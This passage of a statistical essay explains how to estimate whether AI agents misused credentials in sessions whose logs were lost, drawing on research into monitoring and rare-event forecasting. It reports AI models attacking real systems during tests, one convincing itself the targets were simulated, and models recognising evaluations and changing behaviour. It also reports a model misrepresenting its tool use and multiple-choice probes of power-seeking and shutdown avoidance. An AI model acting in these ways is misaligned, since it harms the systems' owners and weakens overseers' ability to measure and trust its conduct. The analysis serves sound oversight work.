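A flat prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. It gives $M(n)=1/(n+1)$, so the answer is $1-72{,}001/100{,}001$, or 28 per cent. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. Statisticians designed it to give consistent answers whatever scale they use for the rate. For large $n$ it gives $M(n)\approx1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, so the answer is $1-\sqrt{0.72}$, or 15 per cent. Someone who expects misuse to be rare might instead choose an exponential prior with a mean of one in a million. That gives $M(n)=1/(1+n/1{,}000{,}000)$, so the answer is $1-1.072/1.1$, or 2.5 per cent.

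| Prior for the rate | Probability of the event before the search | Probability after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 99.999% | 28% |
| Jeffreys | 99.8% | 15% |
| Exponential, mean one in a million | 9.1% | 2.5% |

The middle column explains most of the disagreement. A flat prior puts half of its probability on rates above 50 per cent, though people often choose it to avoid assuming anything. Someone who believed it would expect agents to misuse credentials in about 50,000 of the 100,000 sessions, and would give a one in 100,001 chance to there being no misuse in any of them. The search multiplies the probability of the event by 0.28 under both the flat and the exponential priors. The flat prior gives a high answer because it made the event nearly certain before the search.

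Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that this conflict is general. The flat and Jeffreys priors belong to the $\text{Beta}(a,a)$ family of priors, which statisticians often call noninformative. For the company, this family gives an answer of about $1-0.72^a$, which is 28 per cent for the flat prior ($a=1$), 15 per cent for the Jeffreys prior ($a=0.5$), and approaches zero as $a$ does. In many problems the data soon outweigh such differences, but not when nothing has been found. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis can't be called objective if reasonable noninformative priors disagree this much.

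They recommend using whatever is already known. In their example, a dye that radiologists use causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old dye. If we instead start by expecting the new dye's risk to equal the old dye's, and are 95 per cent sure that it is less than five times the old dye's, the upper limit after 167 patients is 0.11 per cent.

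Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious estimate can make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a probability of less than 2 per cent that she had the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gave 5.3 per cent. The officer would make the same mistake if she used an upper limit for her monitor's false-alarm rate when judging a flagged session, because it would make real misuse look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that adding several upper limits together gives a total that is more pessimistic than the 5 per cent level suggests.

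### Laplace's rule of succession

The flat prior has a long history. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to ask how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen. His rule of succession says that if something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of misuse in the next session after 72,000 clean ones is 1 in 72,002. The probability that it is clean is 72,001/72,002, and if it is, the probability that the one after that is clean is 72,002/72,003. Multiplying 28,000 of these fractions gives the probability that all 28,000 sessions are clean. Everything cancels except 72,001/100,001, or about 72 per cent, so the probability of at least one misuse is the same 28 per cent.

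Multiplying 1/72,002 by 28,000 gives the expected number of undetected misuses, 0.39. The probability of at least one is lower, because the expected number counts every misuse, and if the rate is high there are likely to be several.

The 28 per cent can also come from a method with no explicit prior. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* describes Hinkley's predictive likelihood, which in this case gives each possible number $y$ of undetected misuses a weight of $0.28^y$ and scales the weights to add up to 1. The probability of no undetected misuses is then 72 per cent. I don't count this as independent support for the flat prior's answer, because the weights imply that every total was equally plausible before the search, which is just as odd an assumption about an agent.

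### If the system may be unable to do it

None of these priors allows for $p$ being exactly zero, a possibility that software engineers take seriously. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) observe in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that many development practices aim to make software correct, while safety requirements are usually stated as probabilities of failure, and that people rarely combine the two kinds of reasoning. For the company, a rate of zero would mean that something made misuse impossible, for example that no agent could ever see someone else's key. A login system that refuses such keys would not be enough, because presenting a key counts as use even if the system refuses it.

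Let $z$ be the officer's credence that the system is incapable of misuse. A capable system produces a clean search with probability $M(72{,}000)$ and an incapable one always does, so

$$P(E\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{(1-z)\,[M(72{,}000)-M(100{,}000)]}{z+(1-z)\,M(72{,}000)}.$$

With the exponential prior and $z=0.5$, the answer falls from 2.5 to 1.2 per cent. The search raises the officer's credence that the system is incapable only from 50 to 52 per cent, because a capable system with such a low rate would probably have passed the search too.

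With the flat prior, the same 50 per cent credence in incapability lowers the answer from 28 to 0.0004 per cent, and even a 1 per cent credence lowers it to 0.04 per cent. The flat prior implies that a capable agent would misuse credentials constantly, so a clean search looks like overwhelming evidence that the agent is incapable of misusing them. The flat-prior answer is unreliable because allowing a 1 per cent chance of incapability reduces it by a factor of 700.

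### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

The officer may be able to defend a few statements about the rate but not a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo and others developed for safety-critical software, is meant for this situation. The assessor states a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable answer any of those priors gives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing (2020)*, which applies the method to self-driving cars, presents it as a way to keep the rigour of Bayesian methods while reducing the risk of accidentally misusing them.

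Suppose the officer is 90 per cent sure that the rate is at most one in a million, and has no further opinion. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove that the worst prior in such a problem gathers the credence for each range of rates at a single point. Here it puts the 90 per cent at exactly one in a million and the other 10 per cent at some higher rate $x$. The probability that the event happened is then

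$$\frac{0.9\,(e^{-0.072}-e^{-0.1})+0.1\,(e^{-72{,}000x}-e^{-100{,}000x})}{0.9\,e^{-0.072}+0.1\,e^{-72{,}000x}}.$$

This reaches its maximum of 4.0 per cent when $x$ is about 1.3 per 100,000. That rate is high enough to make misuse likely but low enough that the search could easily have missed it. A much higher rate would weaken the officer's case less, because the search would almost certainly have caught it. If she were only 50 per cent sure that the rate was at most one in a million, the maximum would be 11 per cent.

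Strigini and Povyakalo's version needs only the officer's credence that the system cannot fail. If the officer puts this at 50 per cent and states no other belief, the worst-case answer is 8.7 per cent. The flat prior gave 0.0004 per cent from the same starting credence, so a prior that looks cautious can give an answer over 20,000 times lower than the worst case. If the officer states no beliefs at all, however, the worst-case answer is 100 per cent no matter how many logs the company searches, because there is always some prior that puts nearly all its weight on failure rates so high that only extraordinary luck could explain the clean search.

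The method requires a lot of evidence. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, an assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure that some software will handle its next 46 requests correctly. With a flat prior, the assessor needs to see 4,602 requests without a failure. If the assessor takes just three beliefs from that prior and assumes the worst case for everything else, the number rises to 46,861. The worst-case prior also changes with the question and the data, so an answer that is conservative for one purpose may not be for another.

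The method also does not protect against poor records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider records that show when a self-driving car's software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. They find that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative.

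The 4.0 per cent seems more useful to the officer than the 69 per cent from the rule of three, because it bounds the probability she was asked for. But she can rely on it only if she can defend the 90 per cent, and a search that found nothing can't justify that figure.

### When sessions are not independent

The calculations so far treat sessions as independent. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Xingyu Zhao (2026) points out that requests to a language model can share users, stored context and service faults, so 2,000 responses may hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

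How much this matters to the officer depends on where the gaps fall. Suppose the 100,000 sessions came in 1,000 batches of 100, each with its own configuration, and misuse occurs in all of a batch's sessions or none. If the disk failure destroyed whole batches, and the monitor either recognises the misuse in a batch or misses all of it, the company has effectively checked 720 of the 1,000 batches. The limit on the rate rises to 0.42 per cent, a hundred times what it was, and the prediction limit becomes two batches, or 200 sessions. With a flat prior on the rate per batch, however, the probability of at least one misuse is still 28 per cent, because the checked and unchecked parts have shrunk by the same factor.

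If the lost logs were instead scattered evenly, every batch would still have about 80 surviving logs. If the monitor's errors were independent, it would almost certainly catch a bad batch, so a search that found nothing would almost rule one out. If the monitor had the same blind spot throughout a batch, it would miss one bad batch in ten, and the flat prior would give a probability of about 10 per cent that the event happened. So clustering always weakens the evidence about the rate, but it can strengthen the evidence about whether the event happened.

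In Anthropic's review of its test runs, the estimated rate depends on whether the six affected runs are treated as independent. If they are, the 90 per cent confidence interval is 1.9 to 8.4 per 100,000 runs. Anthropic counts them as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company, and three independent incidents would give an interval of 0.6 to 5.5. Even those three may not be independent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four incidents now known happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. The rate was probably much higher in those tests than in the others, so a single average would not describe either group well.

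Statisticians can correct for clustering when they have enough findings. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data (2024)* gives methods that widen a prediction interval according to how much more past counts varied than counts of independent events would. An empty search provides no such variation to measure, and the simplest of these formulas gives an interval of zero width when the estimated rate is zero. The officer therefore has to use knowledge of how the system works to judge which sessions could have gone wrong together.

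### When the model changes

The calculations also assume that the misuse rate stayed the same. Suppose the company switched to a new model after 60,000 sessions, and all the lost logs come from the new one. The search then amounts to checking 54,000 of the old model's 60,000 sessions, but only 18,000 of the new model's 40,000. By the rule of three, the limit for the new model is about 17 misuses per 100,000 sessions, four times the limit for the two models together.

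With a separate flat prior for each model, the probability that neither misused a credential is

$$\frac{54{,}001}{60{,}001}\times\frac{18{,}001}{40{,}001}\approx0.405,$$

so the probability that the event happened rises from 28 to about 60 per cent. With separate exponential priors it rises only from 2.5 to 2.7 per cent. Someone who already expected both models to behave well was relying less on the old model's record, and so loses less when it no longer applies.

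Treating the models as separate may be too strict, because the old model's clean record is some evidence about its successor. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either reusing all old evidence or discarding it. They consider a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer in the same city. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that failures are no more likely in summer. Here, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

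The car's software stays the same in that example, and a new AI model is a bigger change. The three models in Anthropic's July incidents behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real and carried on attacking, Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Three incidents are too few to compare the models' rates of misbehaviour, but they give reason to doubt that one model's record fully applies to the next. An assessor who is less than 90 per cent confident that the new model is no worse should give the old sessions even less weight.

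### When a search stops at the first finding

Bayesians and frequentists disagree most sharply about whether it matters why a search ended. Suppose a reviewer has complete logs of 100,000 sessions, reads them in random order without making mistakes, finds the first misuse in the 50,000th, and then stops. Misuse did occur, and the remaining question is how often.

Suppose a reviewer finds one misuse, in the last of 50,000 logs. If the reviewer had always planned to read exactly 50,000 logs, the 95 per cent upper limit on the misuse rate is 9.5 per 100,000. If the plan was to stop at the first misuse, the limit is 6.0. The limits differ because a frequentist calculates each one from the probability of all results at least as favourable to the agent as the one observed. Under the fixed plan, those results are one misuse or none in 50,000 logs. Under the other plan, they are all the cases in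 which the first 49,999 logs are clean. This is less probable at any given rate, so the limit is lower.

The probability of what the reviewer saw is $50{,}000\,p(1-p)^{49{,}999}$ under the fixed plan, which allows the single misuse to be anywhere, and $p(1-p)^{49{,}999}$ under the other. The constant factor of 50,000 cancels in Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian gives the same answer under both plans. This agrees with the likelihood principle, according to which two results whose probabilities are proportional in this way are the same evidence about $p$. The probability of at least one more misuse in the 50,000 unread logs is 75 per cent with a flat prior and 8.9 per cent with the exponential prior.

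The Bayesian position is attractive because the reviewer's private intentions had no effect on what the agents did. Frequentists reply that they judge a method by how often it misleads people, and that a method includes its stopping rule. Both positions are reasonable, but they answer different questions. In this example, the choice of prior matters much more than the stopping rule.

The disagreement doesn't matter when a search runs to its planned end and finds nothing. The probability of finding nothing is the same whether or not the company would have stopped at a finding, and so is the limit of 4.2 per 100,000.

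Restarting the count after every finding does matter. An agent that misuses credentials in 4.2 of every 100,000 sessions has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 72,000 checked sessions without a finding. If the company announces a fix after each finding and starts again, but none of the fixes works, it will still eventually get a clean stretch, after about 20 attempts on average. Reporting only that stretch would mislead a Bayesian as much as a frequentist, because the likelihood principle applies to all the data and the report would omit about 19 earlier findings.

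Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that a more conservative approach than restarting the count after a fix is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in it and assume that the fix changed nothing. In the example with 46 future requests, Salako and Muhammad (2025) report that one failure raises the total number of requests needed under a flat prior from 4,602 to 9,229. A company that restarted its count would require only another 4,602 requests, however many failures it had already seen.

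## Which other cases the estimate should rest on

The officer's estimate after the same empty search ranged from 2.5 to 28 per cent, depending on the misuse rate she expected beforehand. She would naturally base that rate on other cases, such as the agent's logged sessions, tests of the same model, or agents at other companies. But the rates from these cases can differ by a factor of a hundred, so she has to decide which cases the lost sessions most resemble.

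### One session belongs to many classes

Von Mises's point about life tables was that one man belongs to several groups with different survival figures. The logician John Venn had already made this point in 1876, when he asked how likely a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption was to reach sixty-one. Venn observed that every thing or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

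A lost session at the company might have run on a new model, involved work near stored keys, taken place at night and ended in an error. Each of these facts puts the session in a different class, and the rate at which agents misuse credentials may differ between classes.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every interpretation of probability that offers any guidance, not just frequentism, which defines probability by classes. People who believe in propensities have to say which conditions must stay the same when they imagine repeating a session. Bayesians who base their credences on frequencies have to say which frequencies. A Bayesian can avoid the problem by allowing any credences that are consistent with one another, but Hájek objects that it is then unclear why anyone should act on them.

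Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probability as conditional. On this view, misuse has one probability given that a session ran at night and another given that it involved stored keys, but no unconditional probability. He concedes that this doesn't tell us which probability to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which objective facts should constrain the credence.

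### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If there are good figures for this particular agent, for example, the officer should prefer them to figures for AI agents in general. But each added detail leaves fewer cases to count, and a class that matches a session in every detail contains only that session.

Two narrow classes can also conflict. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, so it is unclear what to believe about someone who is both. The officer would have the same difficulty if the new model misused credentials often, agents with read-only tools did so rarely, and nobody had counted sessions in which the new model had read-only tools.

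Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposes treating the choice of reference class like the statistical problem of choosing between simple and complex models. A class that is too broad ignores useful information, as a straight line through curved data does, while one that is too narrow picks up random noise, like a curve that passes through every point but predicts new points badly. Statisticians have criteria that balance fit against complexity, and Cheng argues that courts can use them to compare reference classes.

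Suppose several companies pool a million fully logged sessions containing 20 misuses, 12 of them in the 100,000 sessions that involved stored keys. Akaike's criterion, a common one, scores a model by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the data and subtracting one point for each rate it estimates. Using separate rates for sessions with and without stored keys adds 15 points and subtracts one for the extra rate, so it is clearly worthwhile. If 3 of the 12 misuses happened on Tuesdays, the Tuesday rate would be twice the rate on other days, but estimating it separately would add only half a point, less than the one point subtracted. The officer should therefore use a rate of 12 per 100,000 for every session that involved stored keys, including those on Tuesdays.

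Cheng acknowledges that nobody knows how to find the best class. The criteria can only compare classes that someone has proposed, which he thinks is enough in court, where each side proposes one. But the officer has no opponent to suggest a feature she has overlooked. The criteria also can't help her choose a class from her own logs, because when there are no misuses to explain, separate rates never fit better than a single rate of zero.

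*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once but remains for any single case. This suggests the company could reasonably estimate how many of its 20,000 lost sessions involved misuse and still have no good way to estimate the probability of misuse in the one session a customer is asking about.

### A hundredfold difference between set-ups

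OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in shows how much the choice of class can matter. The agents responsible were running in tests, without the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or the other safeguards of OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production system prompt and harness (the software that connects it to its tools). In preliminary experiments, the production set-up of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could also reduce the tendency more than 100-fold.

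The type of task mattered too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the message board.

Suppose that tests of the company's agent suggest one misuse in 100,000 sessions. At that rate, as calculated earlier, there is a 24 per cent chance of at least one misuse in the unchecked sessions. If the rate in production is a hundred times lower, the chance is only 0.3 per cent. An officer who thought the two rates equally likely before the search should give the higher one a weight of about a third afterwards, because the search was less likely to find nothing at that rate. Her estimate would then be 8.2 per cent, nearly all of it from the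 possibility that the production rate matches the test rate.

The search would be more decisive if both rates were ten times higher. The test rate would then be one misuse in 10,000 sessions, and the search would have had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding nothing at that rate. The officer could practically rule it out, and her estimate would be 2.8 per cent. She can use her own logs to tell which class fits only if one of the candidate rates is high enough that the search would probably have found something.

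OpenAI's figure shows how large the drop can be, so it is a reason for the officer to consider a wide range of rates when the only evidence comes from a different set-up. It doesn't justify dividing every test rate by a hundred, because both sides of the comparison were tests on ExploitGym tasks. Compromising infrastructure is also different from using a stray key, which an agent might do by mistake while following its instructions.

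### Logged sessions and test runs

The agent's own logged sessions are usually the best place to start, because they involve the same model, instructions, tools and customers. But they can be a poor match if the agent's behaviour changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with several GPT-5 models. Rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes were between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but logs from the same few weeks as a gap in the logs are probably a better guide than older logs from the same model.

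A previous model's record can also be useful. Williams and colleagues tried predicting GPT-5.4's rates by assuming they would match the previous model's. This did better than their more elaborate method in 9 of the 20 categories. But it did worse in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones an analyst would most want to get right.

Test runs can cover situations that rarely arise in real use. If an agent steals a key in a test, the officer can no longer assume it is incapable of misuse. But the rate of misuse in tests may be a poor estimate of the rate in production, partly because models can recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. These figures measure what a model can detect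 when asked. GPT-5.2 also explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already affected alignment test results. It isn't obvious which way it skews them. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check, so tests would underestimate misuse. Or, like Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's July incidents, it might attack a real system because it has convinced itself that nothing around it is real.

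Selecting difficult prompts causes a separate problem. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, report results on real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. For misbehaviours whose rate in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these results correctly predicted the direction of change only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Such tests can help developers find faults, but they are a poor guide to how often those faults appear among ordinary prompts.

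### Rerunning the model on retained prompts

Williams and colleagues start with a random sample of real conversations. They cut each one off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the predicted rate. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the prediction was.

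OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour type, it reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Simulating deployment also gives models few signs that they are being tested, since GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones.

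The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Differences between the simulated and real environments explained most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in what users asked.

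An officer estimating past misuse could rerun the same model on the prompts from the lost sessions, if another system had kept those prompts. The prompts would then be exactly right, but the environment might still differ from the original. Suppose she reruns each of the 20,000 lost sessions ten times and finds two misuses. The estimated rate is one in 100,000, which gives about an 18 per cent chance that the lost sessions contained at least one misuse. Because this estimate is based on only two misuses, it is very uncertain, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate corresponds to a chance of 2 to 51 per cent.

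The reruns estimate the chance of misuse before the sessions ran, which the officer can adopt as her credence if she has no other evidence about the outcome. They can't show what happened, because a model that chooses its words at random may act differently each time. They might also help her decide which session to investigate. If both misuses came from the same prompt, that session had roughly a 20 per cent chance of misuse, and she should check whether any other system recorded it.

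Recreating the environment is much harder for agents than for chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting it act on live systems could cause the harm being investigated. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to other services. They then used a third model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6 per cent when the simulator had none of these resources.

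Outsiders usually can't get a company's private prompts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions for OpenAI's models were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. An outsider investigating credential misuse should therefore put little weight on a rate from public chats.

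Replay also can't measure very rare events. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If misuse happens once in a million sessions, rerunning the 20,000 lost sessions once each would probably find none, even though that rate matters when a company runs millions of sessions.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a behaviour that never appeared in testing. They give each prompt an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that produced a harmless reply may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. A few prompts often account for most of the risk.

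Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test set, then use the formula for a larger $n$. For example, if $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000, then $-\ln Q$ falls by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold. The formula then gives about 0.4 per cent for $Q(20{,}000)$. So the riskiest of 20,000 lost sessions might have had a 0.4 per cent chance of misuse, 40 times the chance for the riskiest session in a test set of 1,000.

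Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances. Their forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. Their forecasts of the single worst request across all their settings were that close 72 per cent of the time and underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests rather than only the worst ones, underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

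Another experiment is closer to the officer's problem. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, versus 0.12 for the simpler method. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do in a real session.

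The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in deployment, which again requires the surviving sessions to resemble the lost ones. The forecasts in the experiments also covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Forecasts for a product with billions of uses would need to extend much further.

Measuring a low elicitation probability normally takes thousands of replies to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues use fewer by sampling from an altered version of the model that is more likely to give harmful replies. They correct for the alteration by weighting the replies. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, they count it as one thousandth of a reply. This technique, called importance sampling,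 matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the reference class can depend on a prompt's exact wording. The chance of misuse could vary greatly among prompts that fit the description "a database task", which may be all the officer knows about a lost session.

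In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not an altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards partial replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Either approach could reduce the computation needed to estimate the chance of misuse in a session whose prompt survives, but neither recovers a lost prompt.

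### Estimating a risk without finding an example

All these methods need some sign of the bad behaviour in samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* looks for an alternative, because a harmful input may be so rare that no practical search would find it. In its toy scenario, an AI engineering assistant must never suggest anything that leads to large-scale harm, and a detector flags a suggestion only when 20 internal signals are all unusually strong. If each signal is unusually strong one time in 100, and the signals are independent, the probability of a flag can be calculated as $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, without observing a harmful suggestion.

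The weak point is the assumption that the signals are independent. If one request in a million is of a kind that makes all 20 signals strong together, the probability that they are all strong is at least one in a million. A model that deliberately causes harm in certain situations might well work like this, so an estimate that ignores the correlation could be too low by dozens of orders of magnitude.

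The Alignment Research Center therefore tries to calculate how signals vary together as they pass through a network. One version starts with a bell-shaped distribution of inputs, works out the average and spread of the signals in the next layer, fits a new bell-shaped distribution to them and repeats this until it reaches the output. The organisation acknowledged that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Its later method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), beats ordinary sampling, but on simple, untrained networks with random settings.

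*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies real but small language models and estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs that cause the event often find none and return an estimate of zero. Another method separates the model's internal signals into parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which tends to overestimate rare events. Parulekar and Liu point out that an overestimate may be preferable when missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. But they study the choice of one particular next word, and no one can yet use these methods to give the officer a rate for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

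### Filling a gap from a model of normal behaviour

When only part of a session is missing, the steps around the gap are evidence about what happened in it. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci and Grosu, 2013) addresses a version of this problem in which a program's monitor switches off at times to save computing power. Their method learns from complete records how the program usually moves from one state to another, then uses those patterns to calculate the probability that it broke a rule during the gap.

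The method uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the program as being in one of several states, with the next state depending only on the current one. The monitor can't observe the states directly, but each state makes some observations more likely than others. The model updates the probability of each state using the monitor's observations when the monitor is on, and using only the learned probabilities of moving between states when it is off.

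For an agent, the simplest version has two states, normal and violating. Suppose that a normal agent has a 0.001 probability of starting a violation at each step, and that a violating agent has a 0.2 probability of returning to normal. To keep the calculation short, assume that the log shows the state correctly whenever it exists. If ten steps are missing and the agent was normal just before them, the probability of a violation in the gap is

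$$1-0.999^{10}\approx0.010,$$

or 1.0 per cent.

If the agent was also normal at the first step after the gap, the probability should be lower, because some violations would still have been under way. Let $v$ be the probability that the agent is violating at one step. At the next step it is $0.001(1-v)+0.8v$. Starting from zero and repeating this 11 times gives 0.0046, so the agent had a 0.9954 probability of being normal after the gap. The probability that it was normal the whole time is $0.999^{11}$, or 0.9891. Therefore

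$$P(\text{violation in the gap}\mid\text{normal on both sides})=1-\frac{0.9891}{0.9954}\approx0.0064,$$

or 0.64 per cent.

The later step helps more when violations last longer. If the probability of returning to normal is 0.02 per step, a violation that began in the gap would probably continue after it, so normal behaviour on both sides of the gap lowers the estimate to 0.1 per cent. If every violation lasts exactly one step, the estimate stays at 1.0 per cent. An agent may need only one step to use a stolen key, so normal behaviour afterwards may be weak evidence that it didn't use one.

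Bartocci and Grosu also describe "peek events", low-overhead checks of part of a program's state at the end of a gap. For an agent, a useful check might be whether its working memory contains a key that nobody gave it. Such a check could reveal a one-step misuse even after the agent had returned to its task.

This approach works better for logs with some steps missing than for the company's 20,000 lost logs, because a session with no log has no recorded steps from which to infer the missing ones. It also learns its patterns from complete records, so if logging fails mainly when agents are doing something unusual, violations will look rarer than they are.

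Choosing those records is another reference class problem. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives each probability of changing state as a range, to allow for some of the uncertainty. If the probability of starting a violation could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the probability of a violation in the ten-step gap, given normal behaviour on both sides, is between 0.06 and 6.3 per cent.

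## Counting what several incomplete records all missed

The security officer knows that 20,000 logs are missing because her company counted the sessions. Often nobody has such a count. A log that holds 60 actions looks the same whether the agent took 60 actions or 100, so you can't tell from the log alone how much it missed. A second incomplete record of the same period can help, because the overlap between the two shows how much each tends to miss.

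### Estimating a total from two logs

Suppose one log holds 60 actions, another holds 50, and 30 actions appear in both. The first log holds 30 of the second log's 50 actions, or 60 per cent. If the second log is a fair sample of everything the agent did, the first log's 60 actions are also 60 per cent of the total, so the total is 100. Together the logs hold 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different actions, which leaves 20 in neither.

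In general, if the logs hold $a$ and $b$ actions and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{a\,b}{m},$$

and the estimated number in neither log is $(a-m)(b-m)/m$, here $30\times20/30=20$. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch carries marks.

The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 99, with a 95 per cent interval of about 84 to 115. That would mean about 4 to 35 actions are missing from both logs.

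### What can make the estimate wrong

The calculation assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that being in one log makes an action no more or less likely to be in the other. Failures that affect both logs break this assumption. Suppose a network failure stops both logs for a while, and the agent takes 25 more actions in that time. The logs still hold 60 and 50 actions with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 100. But the agent took 125 actions, and 45 of them are unlogged instead of 20.

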